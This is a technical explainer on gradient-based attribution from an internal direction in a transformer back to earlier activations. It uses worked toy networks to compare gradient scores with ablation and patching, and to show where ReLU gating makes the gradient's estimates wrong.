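# Gradient attribution from an internal direction to earlier activations, and how far it captures nonlinear effects

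## Background: activations, directions, gradients and interventions

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each earlier activation in a neural network contributed to a later value in the same network. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes on a given input. The later value might be the activity of one neuron, or a number that tracks how strongly the network represents some concept on that input. These methods score each earlier activation using derivatives, which a computer can obtain for millions of activations at once. Researchers usually check the scores by changing an earlier activation, rerunning the rest of the network and measuring how much the later value changes.

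### The residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and then adds to that vector, layer after layer. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the standard layer as two additions:

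x_mid = x + Attention(N(x))

x_next = x_mid + MLP(N(x_mid))

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head takes a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

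N is a normalisation step. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Interpretability papers often omit N from their equations, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) does. Omitting N is reasonable in a diagram but riskier in a derivative, because the divisor depends on every entry of the vector.

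Since every block adds its output to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. A linear measurement of the stream therefore splits exactly into one term for the initial vector and one for each earlier block. It is harder to explain why a block produced a particular output.

### Three kinds of direction

A direction is a vector w with as many entries as the activation x. The dot product w · x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The sum is how far x extends along w, multiplied by the length of w.

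An MLP neuron's input weights define a direction in the residual stream. The neuron's pre-activation is the dot product of those weights with the normalised stream, plus a bias in models that have one. A nonlinearity then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to explain.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of learned directions, only a few of which are active on any input. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the model's activation vector has dimensions. For an activation vector x, the common ReLU version computes the feature activations as ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a second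 matrix maps them back to an approximation of x. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how active it is on a given x, and a decoder direction, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction. The two directions can differ, and the encoder direction is the one that matters for explaining why a feature became active.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on labeled activations, such as those from sentences with positive or negative sentiment. The probe direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. Ferrando and colleagues stress that a probe's accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. An attribution map for a probe direction can therefore correctly show where the value along that direction came from even if the model doesn't use that value.

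Whichever object supplies the direction, the number under explanation is the target, and an earlier activation that receives credit for it is a source.

### Gradient, Jacobian and chain rule

A toy network with two layers illustrates the terms. The sources are a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. The first layer computes their sum and difference, h₁ = a₁ + a₂ = 3 and h₂ = a₁ − a₂ = 1. The second layer squares each entry, which gives b = (9, 1). We use squaring in place of a real network's nonlinearity to keep the arithmetic easy. For the direction d = (1, 2), the target is t = d · b = 1·9 + 2·1 = 11.

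The partial derivative of t with respect to a₁ is the rate at which t changes when a₁ changes slightly and a₂ stays fixed. The gradient of t is the list of all its partial derivatives. When the later quantity is a vector, the rates form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one row per later entry and one column per earlier entry. The Jacobian of the first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The square of h has slope 2h, so the Jacobian of the second layer has the rows (6, 0) and (0, 2).

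By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the two, with rows (6, 6) and (2, −2). The gradient of a single target doesn't require that full matrix. A backward pass starts from d, multiplies it by the last layer's Jacobian to get (6, 4), and multiplies that by the first layer's Jacobian to get (10, 2). So t rises by about 10 per unit of a₁ and by about 2 per unit of a₂. The intermediate vector (6, 4) is the gradient with respect to h, so obtaining it takes no extra computation.

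These rates hold at the current activations only. At a₁ = 3 the first of them would be 16.

### Interventions as the reference

A researcher can measure a source's effect on a target by overwriting the source, recomputing everything after it and comparing the target before and after. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect as the metric on the run with the source's replacement value minus the metric on the untouched run. The paper's metric is a function of the model's output, but the same definition works when the target is a number inside the model.

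The definition leaves the replacement value open, and each choice poses a different question.

Zero ablation sets the source to zero and measures the effect. For a block's output, this means adding nothing to the stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that zero is an arbitrary value for most components. The practical problem, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), is that later layers were trained with the component's usual output in the stream, so removing it can push them into states unlike their normal ones. This objection is weaker for a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is zero on most inputs anyway.

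Mean ablation replaces the source with its average over a set of inputs, so it measures what the source's departure from that average contributes on the current input. Resample ablation replaces the source with its value on another input, drawn at random, and averages the results over many draws. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. They keep whatever those inputs have in common, such as the fact that all are English sentences.

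Activation patching usually replaces an activation with one from another input, which the researcher has picked to differ in a single respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt locates the parts that handle language. Patching does not detect components that matter in the same way for both prompts.

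The toy network shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a₁ is 0 on half of the reference inputs and 4 on the other half, and a₂ is 1 on all of them.

| Intervention on a₁ | Value inserted | Target afterwards | Change from 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 3 | −8 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | 0 or 4 | 3 or 43, on average 23 | +12 |
| Patching from one input with a₁ = 4 | 4 | 43 | +32 |

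Mean and resample ablation can give different results even when they use the same reference inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resample ablation inserts activations separately and averages their effects. The two methods are guaranteed to give the same result only if everything downstream is linear.

Ablation methods also give different results in real models. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ranked the components by damage under each method, then compared each ranking with the one obtained by patching in activations from a matched prompt with different names. The rank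 correlation was 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resample ablation, but 0.590 for zero ablation.

They explain that a replacement value deletes information about the input and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. Any constant deletes everything the component carried about the input, so damage beyond this minimum cannot come from lost information. For the median component, the minimum was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, so zero ablation measured mostly spoofing on this task.

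The result of patching also depends on which run receives the patch. Researchers can put a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) or a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising). Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that is active only if A and B both are. Noising A alone breaks C, so A looks necessary. Denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone leaves C active, and denoising A alone restores it. Something like this second case occurs in language models, where backup attention heads partly take over for a disabled head and make it look less important than it was.

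### Total effects and single paths

All the interventions so far let the change spread through every later layer, so they measure the total effect of a source. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) explains it on a network with two residual layers, whose output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x occurs four times, once for each route from input to output. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, we change x only in the f₀(x) inside f₁ and leave the other three copies alone.

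Patching only the direct route from A to C distinguishes two cases that look the same in ordinary patching. A may influence C only through B, or A may influence C directly while B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching of A changes C in both cases, but patching the direct route changes C only in the second.

The literature uses "direct effect" in more than one sense. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced path patching, held the other attention heads at their original values but recomputed the MLPs and the normalisation, so influence that travelled through an MLP counted as direct. In the stricter sense, a direct effect skips all the intermediate nonlinear layers, which is closer to what a gradient with those layers blocked would estimate.

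### Why anyone bothers with gradients

Interventions take a lot of compute because each source needs its own rerun on every prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports around ten thousand connections between components in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, which is too many to run a forward pass for each.

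A single backward pass computes the derivative of one target with respect to all sources. Estimating the effects of patching also requires the activations on both prompts, so the total is two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of sources. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied this method to every connection in a model's computational graph at once.

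Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed patching and the gradient estimate on single MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. On indirect object identification, patching every neuron took 125.24 seconds per layer and the gradient estimate took 0.29 seconds. On their two other tasks, the gradient estimate was roughly 190 and 240 times faster. These speedups are far smaller than the number of neurons, presumably because interventions can share a batch, but they still determine what is feasible across dozens of layers and thousands of prompts.

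Gradients save computation when there are many sources and few targets. One backward pass estimates the effect of every source on a single target, whereas one intervention measures the effect of a single source on all later targets. For a thousand target features and one suspect component, ablating the component therefore takes less computation. The two methods can also be combined, as when Kramár and colleagues use gradients to rank the candidates and then patch the highest-ranked ones.

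### Three questions for one map

The gradient measures how sensitive the target is to a small change in each source. In the toy network, it is 10 for a₁ and 2 for a₂.

The reader may instead want to know how much each source contributed to the target. Answering this requires a baseline, a state in which the sources count as absent. If the baseline is a₁ = a₂ = 0, where the target is 0, there are 11 units to divide between the sources. One standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual activations. It assigns 10 units to a₁ and 1 to a₂.

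Intervening on a₁ by setting it to zero lowers the target by 8. Setting a₂ to zero instead raises the target by 1, from 11 to 12, even though a₂ has a positive gradient and a positive share of the total.

All of these numbers are correct. Li and Janson argue that because a gradient is local, it can misjudge a component's importance in a highly nonlinear model, even after averaging over many inputs. The toy network supports this when importance is measured by ablation. But a claim that a gradient map is accurate or wrong means little unless its author states which of the three questions the map was meant to answer and, for the last two, the replacement value.

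## Computing an attribution map for an internal direction

One vector, the gradient of the target at an earlier layer, supplies an estimate for all three questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a direction d, a layer and a token position. If h is the activation vector there, the target is t = d · h, plus a bias if d belongs to a neuron or feature that has one.
2. Run the model on a prompt and store its activations.
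3. Run a backward pass from t to the earlier layer, where the activation vector is x. The result is g = Jᵀd, where J is the Jacobian of h with respect to x.
4. Split x into sources and score each of them with g.

The transpose Jᵀ turns d, a direction at the later layer, into g, a direction at the earlier one. Adding a small vector Δ to x changes the target by roughly g · Δ. Each token position has its own g, which is zero at positions after the target's because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions.

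### From vision models to transformers

Researchers first drew such maps for image classifiers. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) attributed between the hidden layers of the classifier GoogLeNet, whereas the usual attribution map of the time was a heatmap of how much each input pixel contributed to a single output class. Readers of their interactive article could click on a detector to see which detectors in lower layers had contributed most to it. They scored each contribution as the activation times the gradient. They trusted this score between adjacent layers because they considered the mapping there essentially linear. They conceded that over longer distances, nonlinear interactions can make the division of credit depend on the path along which the inputs change, but in their experience this effect didn't dominate for high-level features.

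Work on transformers started with their linear parts. *Observable Propagation* (2023) starts with a linear model, f(x) = Wx. A direction n at the output corresponds exactly to the direction Wᵀn at the input, since n · Wx = Wᵀn · x. An attention head is also linear if its attention weights are treated as constants. It then applies one fixed matrix, its OV matrix, to the vector of every token it reads. To trace a direction back through two heads, one multiplies it by the transposed OV matrix of the later head and then by that of the earlier head.

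An MLP has no such matrix, so in early 2024 researchers began using the MLP's gradient on a particular prompt instead. This technique, called MLP linearisation, let them trace a sparse-autoencoder feature back through the MLP that produced it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy transformer with two numbers in its residual stream is enough to show every step. It has one attention head, one MLP neuron and no normalisation. Its vocabulary has four words, with these embeddings: "red" is (0, 4), "car" is (2, 0), "big" is (0, 2) and "old" is (2, 2).

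The prompt is "red car", and the target is at "car". The head gives each word a constant weight of one half, and its OV matrix swaps the two entries of each vector it reads. The head therefore adds (2, 0) from "red" and (0, 1) from "car" to the embedding of "car", which gives x = (4, 1).

The MLP neuron has input weights (1, −3) and a bias of 1, so its pre-activation is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. This is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The neuron adds its activation to the second entry of the stream, which gives h = (4, 3). The target is a feature with encoder direction d = (1, 1) and bias −2, so t = 4 + 3 − 2 = 5.

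For the backward pass, the Jacobian of h with respect to x has rows (1, 0) and (1, −2). The −2 is the sum of 1, which the second entry of x contributes directly, and −3, which it contributes through the neuron. Multiplying the transposed Jacobian by d gives g = (2, −2).

### Three scores

| Score | First entry | Second entry | Sum | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 2 | −2 | | target per unit of source |
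| g × activation | 8 | −2 | 6 | target |
| g × (activation on "big car" − current activation) | −2 | 0 | −2 | target |

The gradient alone measures sensitivity, so it can be large even for a source whose activation is zero on this prompt. Comparing gradients across sources is fair only if one unit of activation means the same thing for each source.

Gradient × activation estimates how much a source contributes to the target, compared with setting the source to zero. A positive score means the source supports the target, and zero ablation should change the target by minus the score. In the toy network, setting all of x to zero should lower t by 6, and t does fall from 5 to −1.

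The last score uses a value from another run in place of zero and estimates the change that activation patching would cause. On "big car", x is (3, 1), so the estimated change is −2, which agrees with the toy network's value of t = 3 for that prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced this score for pairs of matched prompts, usually to explain a difference between two output scores. But the formula doesn't require an output, and Nanda notes that the metric can be the activation of a neuron in the middle of the model. Gradient × activation is the special case in which the other value is zero, with the sign reversed. Using the average over a dataset as the other value estimates the effect of mean ablation.

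The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch, which matters when the network is nonlinear. On "old car", x is (3, 2) and the neuron's pre-activation is −2, so it is off. The gradient there is (1, 1) and the target is 3. Patching from "old car" into "red car" therefore has an estimated effect of −4 and a true effect of −2. Patching from "red car" into "old car" has an estimated effect of 0 and a true effect of +2.

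Olah and colleagues made a similar distinction when they looked for a way to group GoogLeNet's neurons so that a person could understand them. A grouping should describe the activations to show what the network detected, the gradients to show what would change the network's behaviour, and the products of activations and gradients to show what caused the present behaviour.

### Affine maps and the bias term

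All three scores are exact when the target is an affine function of x, a weighted sum plus a constant, t = w · x + c. The gradient is then w everywhere, so the target changes at the same rate however far x moves. Setting a source to zero removes exactly its gradient × activation from the target, and replacing x with x′ changes the target by exactly w · (x′ − x).

The constant c has zero derivative with respect to x, so it is not attributed to any source. If the map's entries should add up to the target, c needs a separate entry. In the toy example, the target is t = 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 as long as the neuron stays on. The sources add up to 6, and the remaining −1 is the neuron's bias of 1 plus the encoder's bias of −2. In a deeper model, each bias's contribution must also be multiplied by the weights between it and the target. The biases can be left out when the aim is only to find which inputs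 would drive a feature, because they are the same for every input.

Comparing the sum of the scores with the target takes little compute, but it can miss nonlinear effects. It does detect the curvature in the squaring network from the background section, which has no biases. The gradient × activation scores there are 10 · 2 = 20 and 2 · 1 = 2, which add up to 22, while the target is 11. But a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs always passes the test, because it is exactly affine for small changes around any ordinary input. The toy network passes on "red car", yet its scores mispredict the effect of the patch from "old car" by a factor of two.

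### Why the target comes before its own ReLU

The toy feature's activation is ReLU(5) = 5. The ReLU has a slope of 1 at 5, so the gradient is the same whether the target is the value before or after the ReLU.

Suppose instead that the encoder bias is −8. The pre-activation is then −1, so the feature is inactive. The slope of the ReLU at −1 is 0, and the chain rule multiplies every earlier derivative by that slope, so every attribution in the feature's map is 0. The pre-activation still has the gradient (2, −2), and its map has contributions of 6 from the sources, 1 from the neuron's bias and −8 from the encoder bias.

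Sparse features are inactive on most inputs, so a target placed after the ReLU would usually yield no map. Using the pre-activation also lets a researcher investigate why a feature stayed off, or how far it was from turning on. For a probe with a sigmoid output, the score before the sigmoid is also the better target, because the sigmoid flattens out when the probe is confident.

When the attribution target is the pre-activation, a source that raises it from −5 to −1 can receive 4 units of credit, even though the feature is zero in both cases and nothing downstream changes. The map therefore explains the feature's input, and it explains the feature's activation only on examples where the feature is active.

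### One vector, several maps

Single entries of the residual stream rarely mean anything on their own, so the 8 and −2 in the table are of little use. Nanda describes splitting an activation into more useful parts, either by separating its elements, for example by token position, or by writing it as a sum of vectors of the same shape. The dot product of g with x is the sum of the dot products of g with the parts, so each way of writing x as a sum gives a different map without another backward pass.

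**Layers and heads.** The stream at "car" is the sum of the embedding (2, 0), which scores 4, and the head's output (2, 1), which scores 2. In a real model, each earlier attention head and each earlier MLP has its own score.

A head's score can be split by source token, because the head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads. The score for one pair of head and source token is the attention weight times g · (W_OV x_s), where x_s is the vector the head reads at that token. For example, if a head contributes 4 through "red" and −2 through "car", the two effects partly cancel and the head's total is 2.

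**Earlier features.** Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on x has three features with decoder vectors (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their activations on this prompt are 1, 2 and 0. The dot product of g with a feature's decoder vector is the virtual weight from that feature to the target, which is how much the target increases per unit of the feature's activation. The virtual weights here are 2, 2 and −2, and multiplying them by the activations gives contributions of 2, 4 and 0. The third feature contributes nothing on this prompt but would suppress the target if it were active.

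In this example the features reconstruct x perfectly. Real autoencoders leave a reconstruction error, so the map also needs a separate term, g · error. If that term is large, the features leave out much of the explanation.

Using d in place of g here gives virtual weights of 3, 1 and 1. These depend only on the trained weights, so they hold for every prompt, but they ignore the MLP between the two layers. As a result, the third feature's weight has the wrong sign.

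**Token embeddings.** De-embedding takes the dot product of g with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, including tokens not in the prompt. This ranks the tokens by how strongly they should drive the target from that position. For a path through a head, g first has to pass back through the head's OV matrix, which turns (2, −2) into (−2, 2) in the toy network.

| Token | Score at the target's own position | Score through the head, before the attention weight |
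|---|---|---|
| red | −8 | 8 |
| car | 4 | −4 |
| big | −4 | 4 |
| old | 0 | 0 |

Together, the columns suggest a feature for "car" preceded by "red". The second column gives the effect a token would have if the head attended to it fully. Whether the head does so depends on its query and key weights, which need a separate analysis.

De-embedding relies on the gradient more than the other maps do, because it extrapolates to tokens that aren't in the input. According to the first column, replacing the embedding of "car" with that of "red" while keeping the head's output fixed should lower the target by 12, from 5 to −7. In fact, the target stays at exactly 5. The neuron switches off partway between the two embeddings, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't capture this. A de-embedding list is therefore best treated as a set of prompts to try.

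### Direct and total effects

The gradient g used so far came from a backward pass through everything between x and the target, so it sums the contributions of all routes. The toy network has two routes. The one straight along the stream contributes (1, 1) and the one through the neuron contributes (1, −3), so g is (2, −2).

Scoring a source with d instead of g keeps only the direct effect. In code, this can be done with a stop-gradient on the output of each intermediate layer. The direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. For example, the vector (0, 1) that the head copies from "car" has a direct effect of +1 on the target, but it also lowers the neuron's activation by 3, so its total effect is −2. The direct effect is the right choice for finding which components write the target's direction into the stream, and the total effect is the right choice for predicting the result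 of an ablation whose effects spread through the later layers.

Researchers can also differentiate along one chosen route and block the others, which is the gradient counterpart of path patching. Listing every route is infeasible in a deep model because each residual block doubles the number of routes, so 20 blocks give more than a million. The backward pass sums the contributions of all routes without having to list them.

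Total effects have a property that makes them easy to misread. If the gradient runs back to the embeddings, every component in the toy network gets both scores:

| Source | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "red" | 0 | 4 |
| Embedding of "car" | 2 | 2 |
| Head output | 3 | 2 |
| MLP output | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 7 | 10 |

Before the encoder bias is added, the target is 7. The direct effects sum to 7, but the total effects sum to 10 because they count some contributions twice. The two embeddings account for 6 of the target, and the neuron's bias accounts for the other 1. The head's output is computed entirely from the embeddings, so their scores already include its 2 units, along with the half of the MLP's score that doesn't come from the bias.

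According to Nanda, the scores of all heads in layer 7 add up to the score of that attention layer, but a score from layer 7 cannot be added to one from layer 8. Adding across layers counts the same information again each time a layer reads and rewrites it, so the overcount grows with depth. A chart of total effects by layer can therefore show which layers matter more, but its bars aren't shares of a whole. Shares can be computed from either the total effects at a single layer, where the sources together make up everything the target depends on, or the direct effects of all components.

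The total and direct effects of the embedding of "car" happen to be equal because its other routes cancel. The route through the neuron adds 2 to the direct effect of 2, and the routes through the head subtract 2. A total effect can therefore be close to the direct effect even when other routes contribute.

### From one prompt to many

Each g is specific to one prompt. It is (2, −2) for "red car" and (1, 1) for "old car", so a small increase in the second entry of the stream lowers the target on the first prompt and raises it on the second. Even an attribution that is exact on one prompt may not apply to another. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) describes a Jacobian that reproduces a model's output embedding almost exactly when gates, normalisation and attention are treated as constants, but each input needs its own matrix.

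Averaging g over prompts is meant to give a general description of the target's sensitivity. The average of the two toy gradients is (1.5, −0.5), which is the target's average sensitivity but matches the gradient on neither prompt. If most prompts have similar gradients, the average will be close to the gradient on each of those prompts. Averaging only over prompts on which the target is strongly active can make the gradients more similar, but the result then describes only those prompts.

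Averaging gradient × activation scores across inputs can give a different result from multiplying the average gradient by the average activation. For the second entry, the score is −2 on "red car" and +2 on "old car", so the average score is 0. Multiplying the average gradient of −0.5 by the average activation of 1.5 gives −0.75.

The largest use of averaging so far is the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). For a layer ℓ, it computes

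J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over source positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one square matrix per layer. Multiplying it by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. In the terms used here, that direction is an averaged g whose target is the token's output score, apart from the final normalisation. The argument for averaging is that the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes two things: a general disposition to say a word, and the use to which the model is putting the concept at that moment. The average is meant to keep the first.

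What an average Jacobian describes depends on the prompts used to compute it. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues had earlier used Jacobians to build a separate map for each kind of relation, such as the one between a person and the instrument they play ("Miles Davis" to "trumpet"), whereas the Jacobian lens covers text in general. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the output weights directly to a middle layer. This is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which keeps only the direct effect. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers. In some earlier layers, the Jacobian lens still gives readable words when the logit lens doesn't, but in roughly the first third of the model its output is mostly noise too.

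The paper's interventions matter more than its readable word lists because they test whether averaged gradients are useful for changes of realistic size. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the chosen item's lens direction for that of another item in the category. The substitute was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also obtained a vector for each concept by a different method and split it into a part that a few lens directions could reconstruct and a remainder. At equal strength, swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%, although the remainder held about 93% of the vector's variance.

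This is good evidence that an average over a thousand prompts can find directions that affect what the model says. It is weaker evidence for maps of internal features, because the targets were output tokens, which have a fixed meaning across prompts. The experiments also tested what a direction does when someone inserts it, not whether the average correctly attributes a value that the model computed by itself on a particular prompt. The natural starting point for that attribution is still the gradient on the prompt itself, which reflects the effects of active and inactive neurons that the average smooths over.

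## What the gradient sees and misses at a ReLU gate

On any one prompt, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. The gradient on that prompt treats an active neuron as a weighted sum of its inputs and leaves out an inactive neuron. Both treatments are exact until an intervention switches a neuron on or off.

### The gated Jacobian

Let x be the vector that enters an MLP, leaving normalisation aside. The MLP computes

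z = W_in x + b_in

MLP(x) = W_out ReLU(z) + b_out

Each entry of z is one neuron's pre-activation. ReLU has a slope of 1 where the pre-activation is positive and 0 where it is negative. At exactly zero the slope is undefined, and software usually returns 0. Since ReLU acts on each entry separately, its Jacobian is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one, written diag(1[z > 0]). The chain rule then gives

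J = W_out · diag(1[z > 0]) · W_in

The biases don't appear in J, but they help decide which neurons are on.

It helps to write the same thing neuron by neuron. Neuron i has input weights w_i, and c_i is the amount by which the target rises per unit of that neuron's activation. If the target is a direction d in the stream just after the MLP, its gradient is

g = d + the sum of c_i w_i over the active neurons

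In the toy transformer on "red car", the single neuron is on, with w = (1, −3) and c = 1, so g = (1, 1) + (1, −3) = (2, −2). On "old car" the neuron is off and adds nothing to the gradient, so g = d = (1, 1).

In a stack of ReLU layers, each layer has its own mask, a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) writes the output as a product of masked weight matrices applied to the input, plus each bias multiplied by the masked matrices that come after it. So a ReLU network is an affine function of its input whose coefficients depend on which neurons are on.

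### Activation regions and the size of the error

An activation region is a set of inputs that produce the same pattern of active and inactive neurons. Within a region the coefficients are constant, so the gradient's predictions are exact however far the input moves, as long as it stays in the region. For a single MLP, the boundaries between regions are the flat surfaces where some neuron's pre-activation is zero.

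Suppose an intervention adds Δ to x. This changes neuron i's pre-activation by w_i · Δ, and the neuron switches if that change has the opposite sign to z_i and is larger. Call the new pre-activation z_i′. If the neuron was on, the gradient carries its activation down along a straight line to z_i′, which is negative, whereas the true activation stops at 0. If the neuron was off, the gradient keeps its activation at 0, whereas the true activation rises to z_i′. In both cases the true activation ends up higher than the estimate by |z_i′|. Hence, for one MLP,

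true change in the target = g · Δ + the sum of c_i |z_i′| over the neurons that switch

This explains the estimation errors in the toy transformer. The patch from "old car" into "red car" had an estimated effect of −4. The patch leaves the neuron with a pre-activation of −2, and c is 1, so the formula adds 2 to the estimate and gives the true effect of −2.

The formula also shows that a switched neuron makes the true change higher than the estimate if it raises the target, and lower if it lowers the target. A realistic patch to a layer with thousands of neurons will nearly always switch some of them, but their errors partly cancel if the c_i have mixed signs. A neuron that switches only just past zero causes almost no error. The formula is not enough for several MLPs in a row, because an error in one layer shifts the pre-activations in the next.

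### Four small functions

Four functions with one or two sources show the main ways the map fails. None of them has a path that bypasses its neurons. "Predicted change" is the gradient's prediction, and "effect of switching" is the extra term in the formula.

| Target | Current input | Intervention | Predicted change | Effect of switching | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | x = 2 | x to 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
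| ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | x = 1.5 | x to 0 | +1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (0.9, 0) | x₂ to 1 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (1, 1) | x₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the same | (1, 1) | both to 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

### Scores that are too large

In the first row, the gradient is 1 and x is 2, so gradient × activation gives x a score of 2. But setting x to zero lowers the target only from 1 to 0. The extra 1 in the score comes from the first unit of x, which only offsets the bias of −1.

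*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows how abruptly an input's score can change, using a neuron with a bias of −10. The score of the input x is 0 when x is slightly below 10 and jumps to slightly above 10 when x is slightly above 10, although the neuron's output is still barely above 0. The bias then gets a score of −10, so the two scores add up to the output.

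The same jump appeared in a network trained to detect motifs, the short patterns to which two particular proteins bind, in simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. For stretches of letters that resembled a motif, the total gradient × activation score rose suddenly when the log-odds of a real motif versus background reached about 7. The score hardly distinguished stronger matches from each other, so it could give a weak match far too much importance.

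Shrikumar and colleagues found less evidence of the threshold problem on images of handwritten digits. They erased the pixels that a method ranked as most important for one digit relative to another, then measured how far the classifier shifted toward the second digit. Gradient × activation did about as well as integrated gradients, which doesn't have the threshold problem, so they concluded that such failures are uncommon on these images. This evidence is indirect, because the two methods may have shared other errors. Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, which scores differences from a reference input, did better than both in the version that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

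### The wrong sign

The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls, reaching 0 again at x = 2. It is positive only when x is present but not too strong. A network could build it from two neurons that read the same direction, where the second has a higher threshold and pushes the target down.

At x = 1.5, both neurons are on and the target is 1.5 − 2·0.5 = 0.5. Without x, the target is 0, so x contributes +0.5. But the gradient is 1 − 2 = −1, so gradient × activation is −1.5, which wrongly suggests that x suppresses the target.

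The gradient correctly predicts that a small increase in x lowers the target and that reducing x to 1 raises it by 0.5. The error comes from extrapolating to x = 0, past the point where the second neuron turns off. A researcher using the gradient would be right about the effect of a small change in x but wrong about whether x was responsible for the target's value.

### Missed causes

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.9, 0), the pre-activation is −0.1, so the neuron is off and the gradient is zero for both sources. Yet setting x₂ to 1 raises the pre-activation to 0.9 and turns the neuron on.

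Taking the gradient on the other run reduces the error to 0.1. At (0.9, 1) the neuron is on and the gradient for x₂ is 1, so the predicted effect of setting x₂ back to 0 is −1, while the true effect is −0.9. The run where the neuron is on therefore gives the better estimate here, and a researcher who has prompts for both runs can take a gradient on each.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) makes the same point with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero even though x₁ and x₂ can affect the output. It incorrectly describes the displacement needed to reach the active side as small in this example, where x₁ and x₂ have to rise by more than 2 in total. If no realistic input would push a neuron across its threshold, a score of zero is a fair summary. Edge attribution patching is the version of attribution patching that scores connections between components. According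 to *Beyond Patching*, flat spots remain a known failure mode of this method, because the gradient at the clean input can be tiny for a connection that matters causally.

### Redundant sources, and what ablation misses too

The last function in the table, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), rises with the sum of its sources until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At (1, 1) both neurons are on and their slopes cancel, so the gradient is zero for both sources. Removing either source alone leaves the sum at 1 and the target at 1, but removing both lowers the target to 0.

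At (2, 0), the same function also has a target of 1 and a gradient of zero, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the target by 1. An ordinary ablation would therefore expose the gradient's error at this point. At (1, 1), a map full of zeros matches the single ablations exactly, but it doesn't show that the two sources together produce the whole target.

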